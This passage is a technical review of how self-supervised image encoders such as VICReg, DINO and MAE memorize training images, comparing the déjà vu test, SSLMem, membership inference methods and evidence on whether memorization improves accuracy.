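They built two kinds of predictor. One is a ResNet-50 classifier trained with labels to name the hidden object directly from background pieces. Its only purpose is to learn which backgrounds go with which objects.

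The other is a naive Bayes classifier, which works from a list of things visible in the background. An automatic annotation system, Grounded-SAM, supplies tags such as "water" or "pole", and the classifier combines them:

$$P(t\mid v)=P(t)\prod_{k}\frac{P(o_k\mid t)}{P(o_k)}$$

Here t is the hidden object's label, v is the background, o_k is a tag found in the background, P(o_k) is how often the tag occurs overall, and P(o_k | t) is how often it occurs when the hidden object is t. If water appears in 10% of all background pieces but in 80% of those from photographs of gondolas (invented figures), finding water makes a gondola eight times as likely. If poles appear in 5% of all pieces and 50% of gondola pieces, also finding a pole multiplies the probability by a further factor of ten. The method is "naive" because it treats the tags as independent, although poles and water may often appear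 together for reasons unrelated to gondolas.

The experiment divided most of ImageNet's training photographs into three separate sets:

- 300,000 photographs, 300 from each class, to train the predictor
- 300,000 photographs on which to measure memorization
- 500,000 photographs to supply the nearest neighbours

Kokhlikyan and colleagues first checked the new test against the old one on encoders trained only on the 300,000 measured photographs. The ResNet classifier and a second encoder gave similar déjà vu scores for VICReg and Barlow Twins. Both gave DINO a much lower score, as in the earlier comparison of methods.

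When the naive Bayes classifier received more tags, it guessed the object more accurately, and the measured memorization fell. This confirms the earlier concern that a weak reference makes ordinary correlation look like memory.

The totals agree much better than the results for individual photographs, on which the new predictors and the encoders matched only about 40% of the time. Kokhlikyan and colleagues examined the photographs that three reference encoders had all identified from the background, where correlation was presumably strong. The ResNet classifier identified only 58% of these, rising to 86% among the most confident cases. Since its total is still about right, it must make up for these misses by succeeding on other photographs. But any photograph it misses can be wrongly counted as memorized.

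### Released encoders memorize less

The one-model test let Kokhlikyan and colleagues examine publicly released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO trained on all of ImageNet. They found déjà vu memorization in these encoders too, but less than in the same kinds of encoder trained on 300,000 photographs. VICReg and Barlow Twins again memorized more than DINO.

The released VICReg encoder correctly placed the background of one training photograph among pictures of shopping carts, while both predictors were wrong. For a different background, which showed a stove in a kitchen, the predictors predicted "microwave", so a correct answer from the encoder would not be evidence of memory.

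The researchers ranked the photographs by subtracting the entropy of the neighbours' vote from the entropy of the ResNet classifier's prediction. The result is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes and nearly all the neighbours have the same label. The highest-ranked photographs had no clear connection between background and object, and some looked unlike anything else in ImageNet. Those in the middle often belonged to classes that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of garden spider. In these cases, a difference between the encoder and the classifier may reflect confusion between similar labels more than memory.

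Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the released encoders memorize less because a larger training set helps them generalise better. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that training sets of 100,000 and 500,000 photographs gave about the same memorization score, even though the probe gap, which measures generalisation, shrank by more than half in that experiment.

Both results could still be right. The earlier experiment stopped at 500,000 photographs, and ImageNet's full training set has about 1.28 million, so memorization might begin to fall somewhere in between. The design of the one-model test gives some support for a real decline. It uses the same predictor and the same tested photographs for both kinds of encoder, so a lower score means that objects were harder to predict from their backgrounds with the released encoders. Training on more photographs should, if anything, have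 raised the score by teaching those encoders more about which backgrounds go with which objects. The lower score therefore points to weaker memory of single photographs.

However, the two groups of encoders differ in more than the number of training photographs. The released encoders had trained on the 500,000 photographs that supply the neighbours, while the encoders trained on subsets had not. Training would have tied each of those photographs to its own background, which could change which ones lie nearest to a piece of water or sky. The developers of the released encoders may also have used different settings from the researchers, and the experiments with λ show how much one setting can matter. The evidence supports the claim that released ImageNet encoders memorize some training photographs, and probably fewer than the 300,000-photograph versions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of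 dataset size.

### Encoders trained on hundreds of millions of images

ImageNet is small by current standards. DINOv2's developers trained it on 142 million images, which they filtered and deduplicated from 1.2 billion, according to *Predicting Blastocyst Formation in IVF* (2026). DINOv3's developers selected 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion on Instagram, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

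A limited search of the literature found no déjà vu test of DINOv2, DINOv3 or any other encoder trained on hundreds of millions of images without captions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the original DINO from 2021. *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, which used the largest training set of any déjà vu test found, reports significant memorization after training on as many as 50 million pairs of images and captions. Training on tens of millions of images therefore does not rule out the effect, although captions change what a model learns.

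Results from the smaller experiments support conflicting predictions about how much the largest encoders memorize. Larger networks had higher memorization scores, which would suggest more memorization in DINOv3, with its 6.7 billion weights. The number of passes over the training data would suggest less. VICReg's 1,000 epochs on 300,000 photographs amount to 300 million presentations, which would cover less than a fifth of DINOv3's collection once. Showing DINOv3 each of its images 1,000 times would require about 1.7 trillion presentations.

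DINOv3 also has only about four weights per training image, and DINOv2, with 1.1 billion weights, has about eight. VICReg's projector alone had about 500. With so few weights per image, neither DINO model is likely to store much about most of its images, but either could still store a lot about a few, such as pictures that recur in many copies. DINOv2's developers removed duplicates, which should have reduced that risk.

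Many users don't run either of these full-sized networks. *UltraBench 2* (2026) describes how DINOv3's developers used the largest model to train a family of smaller ones, including a vision transformer with 86 million weights. Testing the largest model would not show how much of its memory of images passes to the smaller ones.

Running the test at this scale would be difficult but probably not impossible. The test needs labels, a requirement Wang and colleagues criticised, and Instagram photographs do not come with ImageNet's categories. An object detector could supply labels automatically, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues used one in their work on captioned images. A tester would also need to know which images were in the training set and have a good estimate of what correlation alone can predict across a collection far more varied than ImageNet.

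The table of methods also leaves out masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of images. The evidence on this family comes from membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a given image was in its training set. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) hid parts of an image, had the model rebuild them and measured the error. Errors tended to be lower for training images, and their method identified these images better than the baselines did. This is evidence that the model retains information about the images it was trained on, but it does not establish that the encoder links a particular background to a particular object.

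Researchers have done less of this work on encoders that learn by contrasting views. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) identifies only one earlier membership inference method for them. It also finds that, with some contrastive methods, an encoder's embeddings alone can reveal whether an image was in the training set.

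## Does an encoder respond differently to images it has already seen?

The déjà vu test checks for a stored link between a background and a hidden object. A simpler sign of image memory would be an encoder responding differently to a whole training photograph than to a new one. Wang and colleagues, who criticised the déjà vu test for needing labels, based a measure called SSLMem on this idea. Self-supervised encoders generally give similar embeddings to different views of one image. If training on a particular photograph makes the embeddings of its views more similar than they would otherwise be, the weights must hold some information from that photograph.

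### Two views and two encoders

Any competent encoder will place two crops of the Eiffel Tower photograph fairly close together, because both show ironwork or Paris sky. Closeness alone is therefore no evidence of memory. SSLMem compares encoders f, trained with the photograph, and encoders g, trained without it:

$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{A}(S\setminus x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[d(g(x'),g(x''))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(S)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big]$$

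Here x is the image, x′ and x″ are two random views of it, S is the training set and 𝒜 is the training procedure. d is the distance between two embeddings, and 𝔼 is an average over many pairs of views and repeated training runs. The score is positive when encoders trained on x place its views closer together than encoders that were not.

Suppose g places two views of the photograph 0.9 apart and f places them 0.4 apart (invented figures), a difference of 0.5. To compare training methods, Wang and colleagues then divide each difference by the range of the differences, the largest minus the smallest. If the largest difference is 0.7 and the smallest is −0.6, the range is 1.3 and the photograph scores 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. A score of 0 means no memorization, and a negative score means that g, rather than f, memorized the image.

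Dividing by the range removes the absolute size of the effect from the score. If every distance in the example were a tenth as large, the photograph would still score 0.38.

Measuring memorization exactly would require new training runs for every image, so Wang and colleagues left out 5,000 images at a time. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Both encoders trained on 40,000 shared images. Encoder f also trained on 5,000 candidates, the images being tested for memorization, while g trained on 5,000 other images instead. Without these replacements, g became worse at matching views in general, which would have raised the candidates' scores for a reason unrelated to memory.

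In several ways, the score behaves as a measure of image memory should. It keeps rising during training after the loss and accuracy have levelled off, and it falls when differential privacy limits the influence of each image. It also doesn't depend on the exact alterations used in training. A SimCLR encoder scored 0.339 with its training alterations and 0.308 with 90-degree rotations, which were not used in training.

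### What images that neither encoder saw reveal

Wang and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 images, using MAE encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The extra images come from CIFAR-10's test set.

| Group | In f's training set | In g's training set | Mean SSLMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Yes | No | 0.307 |
| Shared | Yes | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra | No | No | 0.100 |
| Replacements | No | Yes | −0.312 |

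Neither encoder trained on the extra images, so their scores should average 0. Their mean is instead almost a third of the candidates' mean, and it is significantly above 0 in a statistical test in the paper's appendix, although Wang and colleagues describe the scores as close to 0.

Encoder f may be better than g at matching the views of new images. In that case 0 is the wrong baseline, and f's memory of the candidates is closer to 0.307 − 0.100, or 0.207. But this explanation doesn't fit the other results well. A general advantage for f should push the candidates' mean further from 0 than the replacements' mean, but the two are almost equally far from 0. The candidates' score also varied little across three random seeds (a standard deviation of 0.013), so a lucky training run is an unlikely cause, and the 0.100 remains unexplained.

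The main finding holds even if one encoder has a general advantage over the other. The candidates test f with g as the reference model, and the replacements test g with f as the reference. Averaging the sizes of the two effects cancels any such advantage and gives about 0.31, so training on an image does pull its views together. But a group with nothing to remember can average 0.1, which means small differences in SSLMem may not reflect memorization.

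If the figures the paper lists as effect sizes are t statistics, as their magnitude suggests, the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.21 among candidates and 0.13 among extra images. The two groups would then overlap considerably, and an image with a score of 0.15 could easily belong to either.

For encoders trained on a subset of about 100,000 ImageNet photographs, the average score for candidates was 0.271 with MAE, 0.301 with SimCLR, 0.309 with DINO on a vision transformer and 0.311 with VICReg. These scores come from the backbone, where Meehan and colleagues had found almost no déjà vu memorization in VICReg.

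Part of the reason may be that the tests use different amounts of the backbone's output. Wang and colleagues kept the output at every position in the image, which gives 100,352 numbers for a ResNet-50 instead of the usual 2,048. They did this so that the score would not depend on any one use of the encoder, but it also means SSLMem can detect memory in numbers that someone who only classifies photographs would average together or discard.

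### Deciding whether an image was in the training set

Membership inference works on a single trained encoder, whereas SSLMem requires training pairs of them. The tester feeds in equal numbers of images from inside and outside the training set and tries to tell the two groups apart from the encoder's outputs. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

It is hard to tell whether an encoder trained on a particular image, because the tester has no second encoder trained without that image for comparison. Crops of a blank wall look nearly identical, so an encoder gives them similar outputs whether or not it trained on the photograph. The test works only if training on an image changes the outputs enough to be distinguished from such differences between images.

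*EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first method for detecting which images a contrastive encoder was trained on. It makes ten views of an image, embeds each one, and calculates the cosine similarity of all 45 pairs. A small classifier then predicts from these similarities whether the image was in the training set, with higher similarities indicating that it was. To get labelled examples for the classifier, the tester first trains a substitute, called a shadow encoder, on some images and holds others back.

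Liu and colleagues tested encoders trained with MoCo, a view-matching method similar to SimCLR that pushes new embeddings away from a queue of earlier ones. Their best classifier correctly judged whether an encoder had trained on an image for 86% to 91% of images from CIFAR-10 and 89% to 97% from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. Accuracy within these ranges depended on how much the tester knew about the encoder's training. Each encoder had trained on only 10,000 images for 1,600 epochs, which is close to ideal for memorization. Accuracy fell as the training set grew.

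Such high figures have not always held up. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* applied the same kind of test to the encoder design Liu and colleagues had used, the first version of MoCo with a ResNet-18 backbone. This encoder was trained on 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The test was right 50.0% of the time, even though the testers already knew 2,000 of the training images.

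With the third version of MoCo, three membership tests reached accuracies between 62% and 79%, depending on the backbone. The paper concludes that encoders with better features reveal more about their training images, but something else in the training recipe must also matter. With a ResNet-18, the second and third versions classified new images about equally well, at 52.3% and 52.1%, yet the accuracy of the membership tests rose from 59–67% with the second version to 72–76% with the third.

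Liu and colleagues also tried their method on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, and reported accuracies of 66% to 75%. This result deserves little weight. OpenAI had not published the training set, so they used pictures from Google and Flickr that might have been in it as the members. For non-members, they pasted pairs of unrelated pictures side by side to make images that CLIP would not have seen. Two crops of such an image can show different scenes, which would make their embeddings less alike whether or not CLIP had trained on anything similar, so the method may only have been telling collages from ordinary pictures.

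### Rebuilding errors and parts of objects

Comparing views is almost useless for testing whether a masked autoencoder has seen an image. When Li and colleagues tried it on MAE encoders, it was right 50% to 51% of the time. Their own method, which measures how accurately the model rebuilds hidden patches, was right 68% to 89% of the time on the same encoders. Rebuilding patches requires a decoder, but developers often release only the encoder, so the method uses a separate decoder that is trained on other images and then adjusted to fit the encoder.

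Its accuracy rose with the size of the encoder. On CIFAR-10, it was 73% for a network with 86 million weights and 89% for one with 632 million. Accuracy on the smallest network also rose with longer training, from 52% after 100 epochs to 73% after 500. All these encoders were trained on small collections, and even the smallest network had hundreds of weights per image.

*A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder* (Zhu, Zha and colleagues, 2025) describes PartCrop, a method intended to cover both families of training task. PartCrop cuts 128 small pieces out of a picture, each covering 8% to 20% of its area, and compares the embedding of each piece with the encoder's output at every position in the whole picture. A piece showing a dog's muzzle should match best at the muzzle, and Zhu and colleagues noticed that the match tends to be more concentrated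 in training images. PartCrop summarises this concentration across all the pieces and passes the summary to a small classifier.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of PartCrop and of the view comparison by Liu and colleagues when the tester knows half of the training set.

| Encoder | Views, CIFAR-10 | PartCrop, CIFAR-10 | Views, Tiny-ImageNet | PartCrop, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
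| MAE | 53.2 | 57.7 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| DINO | 66.4 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 56.1 |
| MoCo | 60.8 | 78.8 | 62.3 | 73.8 |

PartCrop does better on MAE and MoCo, and the comparison of views does better on DINO, so a poor result from either test is weak evidence that an encoder has kept nothing. PartCrop's results also worsened in most cases when the tester had to train the classifier on a different dataset. Its accuracy on MAE then fell to between 52% and 57%.

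### More data and larger encoders

Zhu and colleagues then trained encoders on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet. As the training data grew, PartCrop's accuracy fell steadily for MAE. For DINO it rose between 1% and 10% and then fell, and for MoCo it kept rising, reaching 66.0% on the full dataset. The researchers suggest that MoCo has to make finer distinctions to tell more images apart, and that this sharpens its response to parts of training images until the network runs out of capacity. When they tested a MoCo encoder trained on about 13 million images, PartCrop's accuracy dropped to 51.4%.

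Larger encoders generally revealed more about their training images, both in the experiments by Li and colleagues and in the déjà vu tests. DINOv3's large size therefore suggests that it would reveal more about its training images, while its large training set still suggests that it would reveal less.

An average accuracy of 51.4% is close to guessing, but it could still reflect strong memories of a small fraction of the images. A test that recognised 2.8% of the training images with certainty, and called every other image new, would also score 51.4%. Out of 13 million images, 2.8% is about 360,000. The same average could equally come from a very faint trace of every image. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to report how many training images the method can identify while almost never mistaking a new image for a training image.

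### Why MAE ranks differently on the two memory scores

Wang and colleagues ran both SSLMem and a version of the déjà vu test on MAE, DINO and VICReg. The déjà vu figures in this table are the percentages of images that count as memorized.

| Encoder | SSLMem, CIFAR-10 | Déjà vu, CIFAR-10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà vu, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 | 27.4 | 0.271 | 21.3 |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5 | 0.309 | 20.1 |
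| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2 | 0.311 | 20.6 |

MAE has the lowest SSLMem score and the highest déjà vu score on both datasets. Its déjà vu lead is only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, with standard deviations as large as 1.5 points, so Wang and colleagues overstate the difference when they call its scores "much higher". For example, the MAE and VICReg results on ImageNet are too close to rank with confidence.

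The training tasks give a reason to expect this order. Storing a link between visible water and a hidden dam directly reduces an MAE's loss, and the déjà vu test measures this kind of link. Wang and colleagues propose this explanation for MAE's high score.

MAE's low SSLMem score has a similar explanation. DINO and VICReg train directly on the agreement between views of an image. MAE's loss compares pixels instead. It rewards similar embeddings only indirectly, because the model must reconstruct the same picture from differently masked copies of a photograph. Training on a photograph therefore puts less pressure on an MAE to give that photograph's views similar embeddings.

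The membership results support this account better than the small déjà vu gap. Li and colleagues found that comparing views barely beat guessing on MAE encoders. Reconstruction errors from the same encoders identified up to 89% of images correctly. The encoders had therefore retained information about their training images, but little of it appeared in the similarity between views.

MAE's SSLMem score is still well above 0, even though SSLMem also compares views. SSLMem uses a second encoder as a reference and compares each image with itself under that encoder, so it can detect a shift much smaller than the ordinary differences between images, such as a blank wall and a busy street. A membership test has to find the shift among those differences. SSLMem also divides by the range, which can turn a small absolute shift into a fairly high score.

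Different tests of an encoder's image memory can therefore measure different effects. Training on a photograph can make the encoder associate its background with its object without making the representations of its different views much more similar, and the reverse is also possible. Whether MAE memorizes more than DINO depends on which of these effects counts as memorization.

Even two versions of the déjà vu test can give different results. In Meehan and colleagues' test, DINO scored less than half as high as VICReg, while Wang and colleagues found almost equal shares of memorized images for the two models. The first study measured a gap in accuracy and the second a share of images, and their training conditions differed, so neither result refutes the other.

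### Looking typical and having been seen

Some researchers have tried to estimate how common an image is in an encoder's training data using only that encoder. One such measure is JEPA-SCORE, which Balestriero and colleagues introduced in 2025 and Park and Um (2026) describe in *Beyond Generative Priors*. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) are a family of encoders that learn by predicting one embedding from another. Park and Um include DINOv2 in this family.

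The score depends on how the embedding responds to tiny changes in the image. The encoder's Jacobian, J, is a table with one entry for each pairing of an embedding number with a pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which that embedding number changes with that pixel value. The singular values of this table, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the encoder stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. JEPA-SCORE adds up their logarithms:

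$$\mathrm{JS}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\log\sigma_i\big(J_f(x)\big)$$

where r is the number of singular values above zero. With two singular values of 4 and 2, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. With values of 1 and 0.5, it is about −0.7.

A simplified case shows why stretching could indicate density. Suppose an encoder spreads its embeddings evenly and has as many outputs as inputs, with no two images sharing an embedding. It must then stretch the regions where images are crowded and compress the regions where they are sparse. The density p(x) of images around x is then proportional to the product of the singular values, so

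$$\log p(x)=\sum_i\log\sigma_i\big(J_f(x)\big)+\text{constant}$$

Real encoders turn about 150,000 pixel values into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, so the relation can only be approximate. Park and Um report that earlier work found higher scores for images from denser regions of the data.

Park and Um applied the score to CIFAR-10 using DINOv2. Among the 25 images with the lowest scores, 60% were birds and 24% were aeroplanes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. They interpret these as subjects that are scarce in the web images DINOv2 trained on, which is plausible.

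A density score alone can't show whether an encoder remembers an image, because it describes the image's surroundings, which thousands of other photographs may have shaped. A new photograph of a dog on a lawn may lie in a crowded region and score high although no encoder has trained on it, while a picture of a stealth aircraft could score low even if it was in the training set. To isolate one photograph's contribution, a researcher would need the kind of comparison SSLMem makes, between the image's scores under encoders trained with and without it.

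## Which images are remembered, and does remembering them make the encoder better?

SSLMem scores each tested image by how strongly an encoder remembers it, so researchers can rank the images. Wang and colleagues found unusual images near the top and argue that an encoder needs to remember such images to work well. But Meehan and colleagues treat memorization as an unintended side effect. The argument that memorization is useful began with classifiers, which learn from labels.

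### Why a classifier may have to memorize rare cases

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tries to explain why the best classifiers fit nearly every training label, including wrong ones. He treats a category such as "bird" as a mixture of subtypes (species, poses and settings), a few of them common and many rare. A classifier may do badly on a subtype until it has seen an example. If it has seen exactly one, it must memorize that example's label to do well on that subtype, because the label can't be inferred from the rest of the training set.

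Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the subtype will come up again. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 bird photographs (invented figures):

- Common subtypes make up 70% of all bird photographs, and each appears many times in the training set.
- 200 uncommon subtypes each make up 1 photograph in 1,000.
- 2,000 very rare subtypes each make up 1 photograph in 20,000.

On average, about 74 of the uncommon subtypes and 95 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once. If one memorized photograph is enough to recognise a subtype, memorizing the 74 lets the classifier get another 7.4% of new photographs right, while memorizing the 95 adds only about 0.5%. The classifier has seen just one example of each subtype, so it can't tell the two groups apart and has to memorize all 169 to gain the 7.4%.

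Feldman's general result puts a price on each single example that a learner fails to fit:

$$\text{err}\ge\text{opt}+\tau_1 k,\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here err is the learner's expected error on new data, opt is the lowest error any learner could reach, and k is the expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong. α is a subtype's frequency and n is the size of the training set, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once. In the bird example, τ₁ is about 0.00046, and multiplying it by 169 gives just under 8 percentage points. Feldman's example has 50,000 samples and 50,000 possible items, and each item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the samples appear once, and a learner that does not fit its data well loses about 7 percentage points of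 accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 ImageNet classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data. For each photograph, they compared the classifiers that had trained on it with those that had not. For about 32% of the photographs, training on the photograph raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these photographs from the training data lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

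They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training photograph clearly improved accuracy on one test photograph, and the two usually looked alike. These pairs are better evidence than the averages because they connect a specific memorized photograph to a specific gain in accuracy. The pairs involve fewer than 1 in 200 of the memorized photographs, although a test set of 50,000 is too small to contain a match for most of those photographs.

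Other work on classifiers gives less support to the idea that memorization helps. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) used a different estimate of each image's influence on itself, and found that removing the least self-influential images hurt a ResNet-50 more than removing the most self-influential ones. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear whether some of the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, suggests that memorization also helps a model combine rare features.

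### The same argument without labels

Wang and colleagues measure memorization in encoders trained without labels through agreement between views of the same image, such as different crops. Crops of an ordinary photograph of a dog on a lawn resemble crops of many other dog photographs, so training on those others will pull its views together even if the encoder is never trained on that photograph. A photograph of something unusual has no similar photographs in the training data, so its views may stay apart unless the encoder trains on it. Unusual images should therefore have higher SSLMem scores.

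To show why this might be useful, suppose that training has brought all views of an unusual image x within a distance c of one another. A new image z differs from the nearest view of x by β. If the embedding changes at most L times as fast as the image, then

$$d(f(x),f(z))\le c+L\beta$$

and the new image lands near the old one. A classifier that later receives a label for x can then apply it to z. If x were the only training photograph of an obscure chapel, and z a new photograph of it, image memory would begin to work as entity knowledge.

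The inequality does not establish that conclusion. β measures a difference in pixels, so it could be very large for a photograph of the chapel from another side. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would also satisfy the inequality, with c equal to 0, so the argument must assume that other categories lie far away. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and describe the result only as a potential link between memorization and accuracy. A good encoder might also handle the chapel well without having seen it, in which case remembering it would help little.

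### Which images encoders memorize

For MAE encoders trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues judged by eye that images with high scores look odd and those with low scores look standard.

They also compared how different networks rank the same 5,000 images by memorization, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.21 to 0.26 between pairs of self-supervised encoders and 0.07 to 0.11 between a self-supervised encoder and a supervised network. This means that two self-supervised encoders rank a pair of images in the same order about 60% to 63% of the time. For a self-supervised encoder and a supervised network, the figure is 54% to 56%, compared with 50% by chance.

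Self-supervised and supervised networks therefore memorize largely different images, but Wang and colleagues overstate the similarity among self-supervised methods when they describe them as memorizing a similar set. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because even two supervised networks, one trained for 10 epochs and the other for 100, had a tau of only 0.13.

Labels probably explain part of the difference. If someone has labelled an ordinary photograph of a cat as "dog", a supervised network can fit that example only by memorizing it. A self-supervised encoder never receives the label, so it treats the photograph like any other photograph of a cat.

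### Removing the memorized images

If remembering unusual images helps an encoder, one trained without them should do worse. Wang and colleagues scored how strongly an MAE encoder memorized each training image, removed the most memorized ones and trained again. For comparison, they removed the same number at random. The table shows their results for encoders trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Test | All images | Without 20,000 most memorized | Without 20,000 random |
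|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe (%) | 68.2 | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| Food-101, linear probe (%) | 59.0 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
| Flower102, linear probe (%) | 60.1 | 51.5 | 55.3 |
| Segmentation (mIoU, higher is better) | 45.4 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.311 | 0.302 |

Removing memorized images did more harm than removing random ones in every row. On ImageNet the difference is 4 points, with standard deviations of about 1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing random images still produces more than half of the drop, which is unsurprising because 20,000 photographs are at least a fifth of the roughly 100,000 in the experiment. The starting accuracy is uncertain, since Wang and colleagues elsewhere give 60.4% for an MAE encoder of the same size on ImageNet.

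The segmentation result is much weaker. Segmentation means outlining the objects in a scene, and it is scored here by mIoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. Removing memorized images and removing random ones gave scores only 0.6 points apart, and the paper gives no margin of error. For this test and for depth estimation, the researchers first fine-tuned the whole encoder on labelled scenes, which may have made up for some of the missing images.

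Even the larger differences show only that the removed images were useful for training, not that the encoder needed to remember them. An encoder might learn about odd angles in general from a photograph of a car taken at an odd angle, and removing many such photographs leaves a less varied training set. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look for pairs like those of Feldman and Zhang, in which removing one photograph harms the encoder mainly on new photographs that resemble it.

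Wang and colleagues also tried to suppress memory directly, by adding a penalty for placing two views of an image close together. Both SSLMem and accuracy fell. But agreement between views helps an encoder group similar images, so the penalty could reduce accuracy even if memory doesn't improve it.

### Typical images can matter more

Joshi and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which images an encoder needs. They argue mathematically that the most valuable images for contrastive training are those whose views most resemble the views of other images in the same category. Such images pull the category together, which makes it easier to separate from other categories.

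In their experiments with SimCLR, they kept the most typical images and found that they could discard 20% of CIFAR-100, and 40% of Tiny-ImageNet or of STL10 (another collection of small photographs), without reducing accuracy. With BYOL, accuracy was 2 points higher after training on 80% of STL10 than after training on all of it. The discarded images tended to show uncommon poses or views, much like the ones Wang and colleagues found to be highly memorized.

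The type of encoder may explain part of the conflict. Contrastive methods learn by comparing images, so typical images can help the encoder group a category together. An MAE's loss treats each image separately, and the removal tests that included a random comparison used MAE. Wang and colleagues ran one related experiment with SimCLR, dropping the 5,000 least memorized of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.3% to 63.2%, but they did not compare this with dropping 5,000 images at random.

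The two groups also selected images by different measures. Joshi and Mirzasoleiman measured how similar each image was to others and did not test whether the encoder had memorized it, so some of the images they discarded may not have been strongly memorized. Their result still counts against the claim that contrastive encoders need unusual images in general.

### Training with differential privacy

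Differential privacy limits how much any single training image can affect the trained network. For two training sets D and D′ that differ in one image, a training procedure 𝒜 must satisfy

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D)\in R)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(\mathcal{A}(D')\in R)+\delta$$

for every set R of possible trained networks. A smaller ε gives a stricter limit, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. In practice, the training program caps each image's contribution to an update of the weights and adds random noise.

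Wang and colleagues trained MAE encoders on CIFAR-10 in this way:

| Privacy limit | SSLMem | Linear probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 69.4 |
| ε = 20 | 0.182 | 54.2 |
| ε = 8 | 0.107 | 33.7 |

They take the falling accuracy as another sign that encoders learn poorly without memory. But the experiment does not isolate memory, because the noise also disrupts what the network learns from thousands of ordinary images. Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) designed this training method in *ViP* and found that heavy noise stops the training loss from improving after a certain number of steps. More training images allow less noise at the same ε, so they used LAION400M, a very large collection of images from the web. Their encoder scored 55.7% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories at ε = 8.

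Wang and colleagues' encoder scored 33.7% at the same ε on only 10 categories. CIFAR-10 is far smaller than LAION400M and was too small for the large batches the method normally uses. The two encoders differ in other ways too, but much of the lost accuracy probably comes from applying the method to so little data.

The size of the loss suggests the same thing. Accuracy fell by 36 points, whereas failing to memorize rare cases lowered accuracy by about 7 points in Feldman's example. If the theory is right, a private network should fail mainly on unusual images, and Feldman cites evidence that private classifiers do. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether their encoders do too.

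The accuracy lost to private training also depends on which part of the system is trained privately. In *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022), a private classifier reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with 96.6% without privacy. It used features from a network already trained on other images without a privacy limit. The small difference shows that the classifier needed little memory of individual CIFAR-10 images, but not whether the underlying network needed memory of its own training images.

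### Can accuracy and memory come apart?

Meehan and colleagues lowered VICReg's déjà vu score by raising λ, with little loss of accuracy. This is the best reason to think that some memory is a by-product, since accuracy should have fallen too if it had depended on those memories.

*When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* links better features to greater leakage, but its results also include a large exception. With a small vision transformer, moving from the first version of MoCo to the second raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 41.6% to 50.9%. All three membership tests stayed between 49% and 52%, close to guessing. The tests may have missed some memorization, but the encoder improved by 9 points without leaking noticeably more about its training images.

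In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, memory and accuracy rose and fell together. They varied how much of each image an MAE had to fill in during training:

| Share of image hidden | SSLMem | Linear probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.283 | 62.1 |
| 75% | 0.307 | 67.4 |
| 80% | 0.300 | 65.1 |
| 90% | 0.249 | 58.8 |

This pattern fits the view that memory is useful, but a well-chosen setting could also improve accuracy and memory without either causing the other.

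The déjà vu and SSLMem tests probably measure different kinds of memory. VICReg's déjà vu effect appears mostly in the projector, so removing it may not make the backbone worse. SSLMem scores come from the backbone, which is much closer to what a classifier uses. The links between backgrounds and objects could therefore be a by-product, even if it is useful for the encoder to learn similar representations for different views of the same unusual image.

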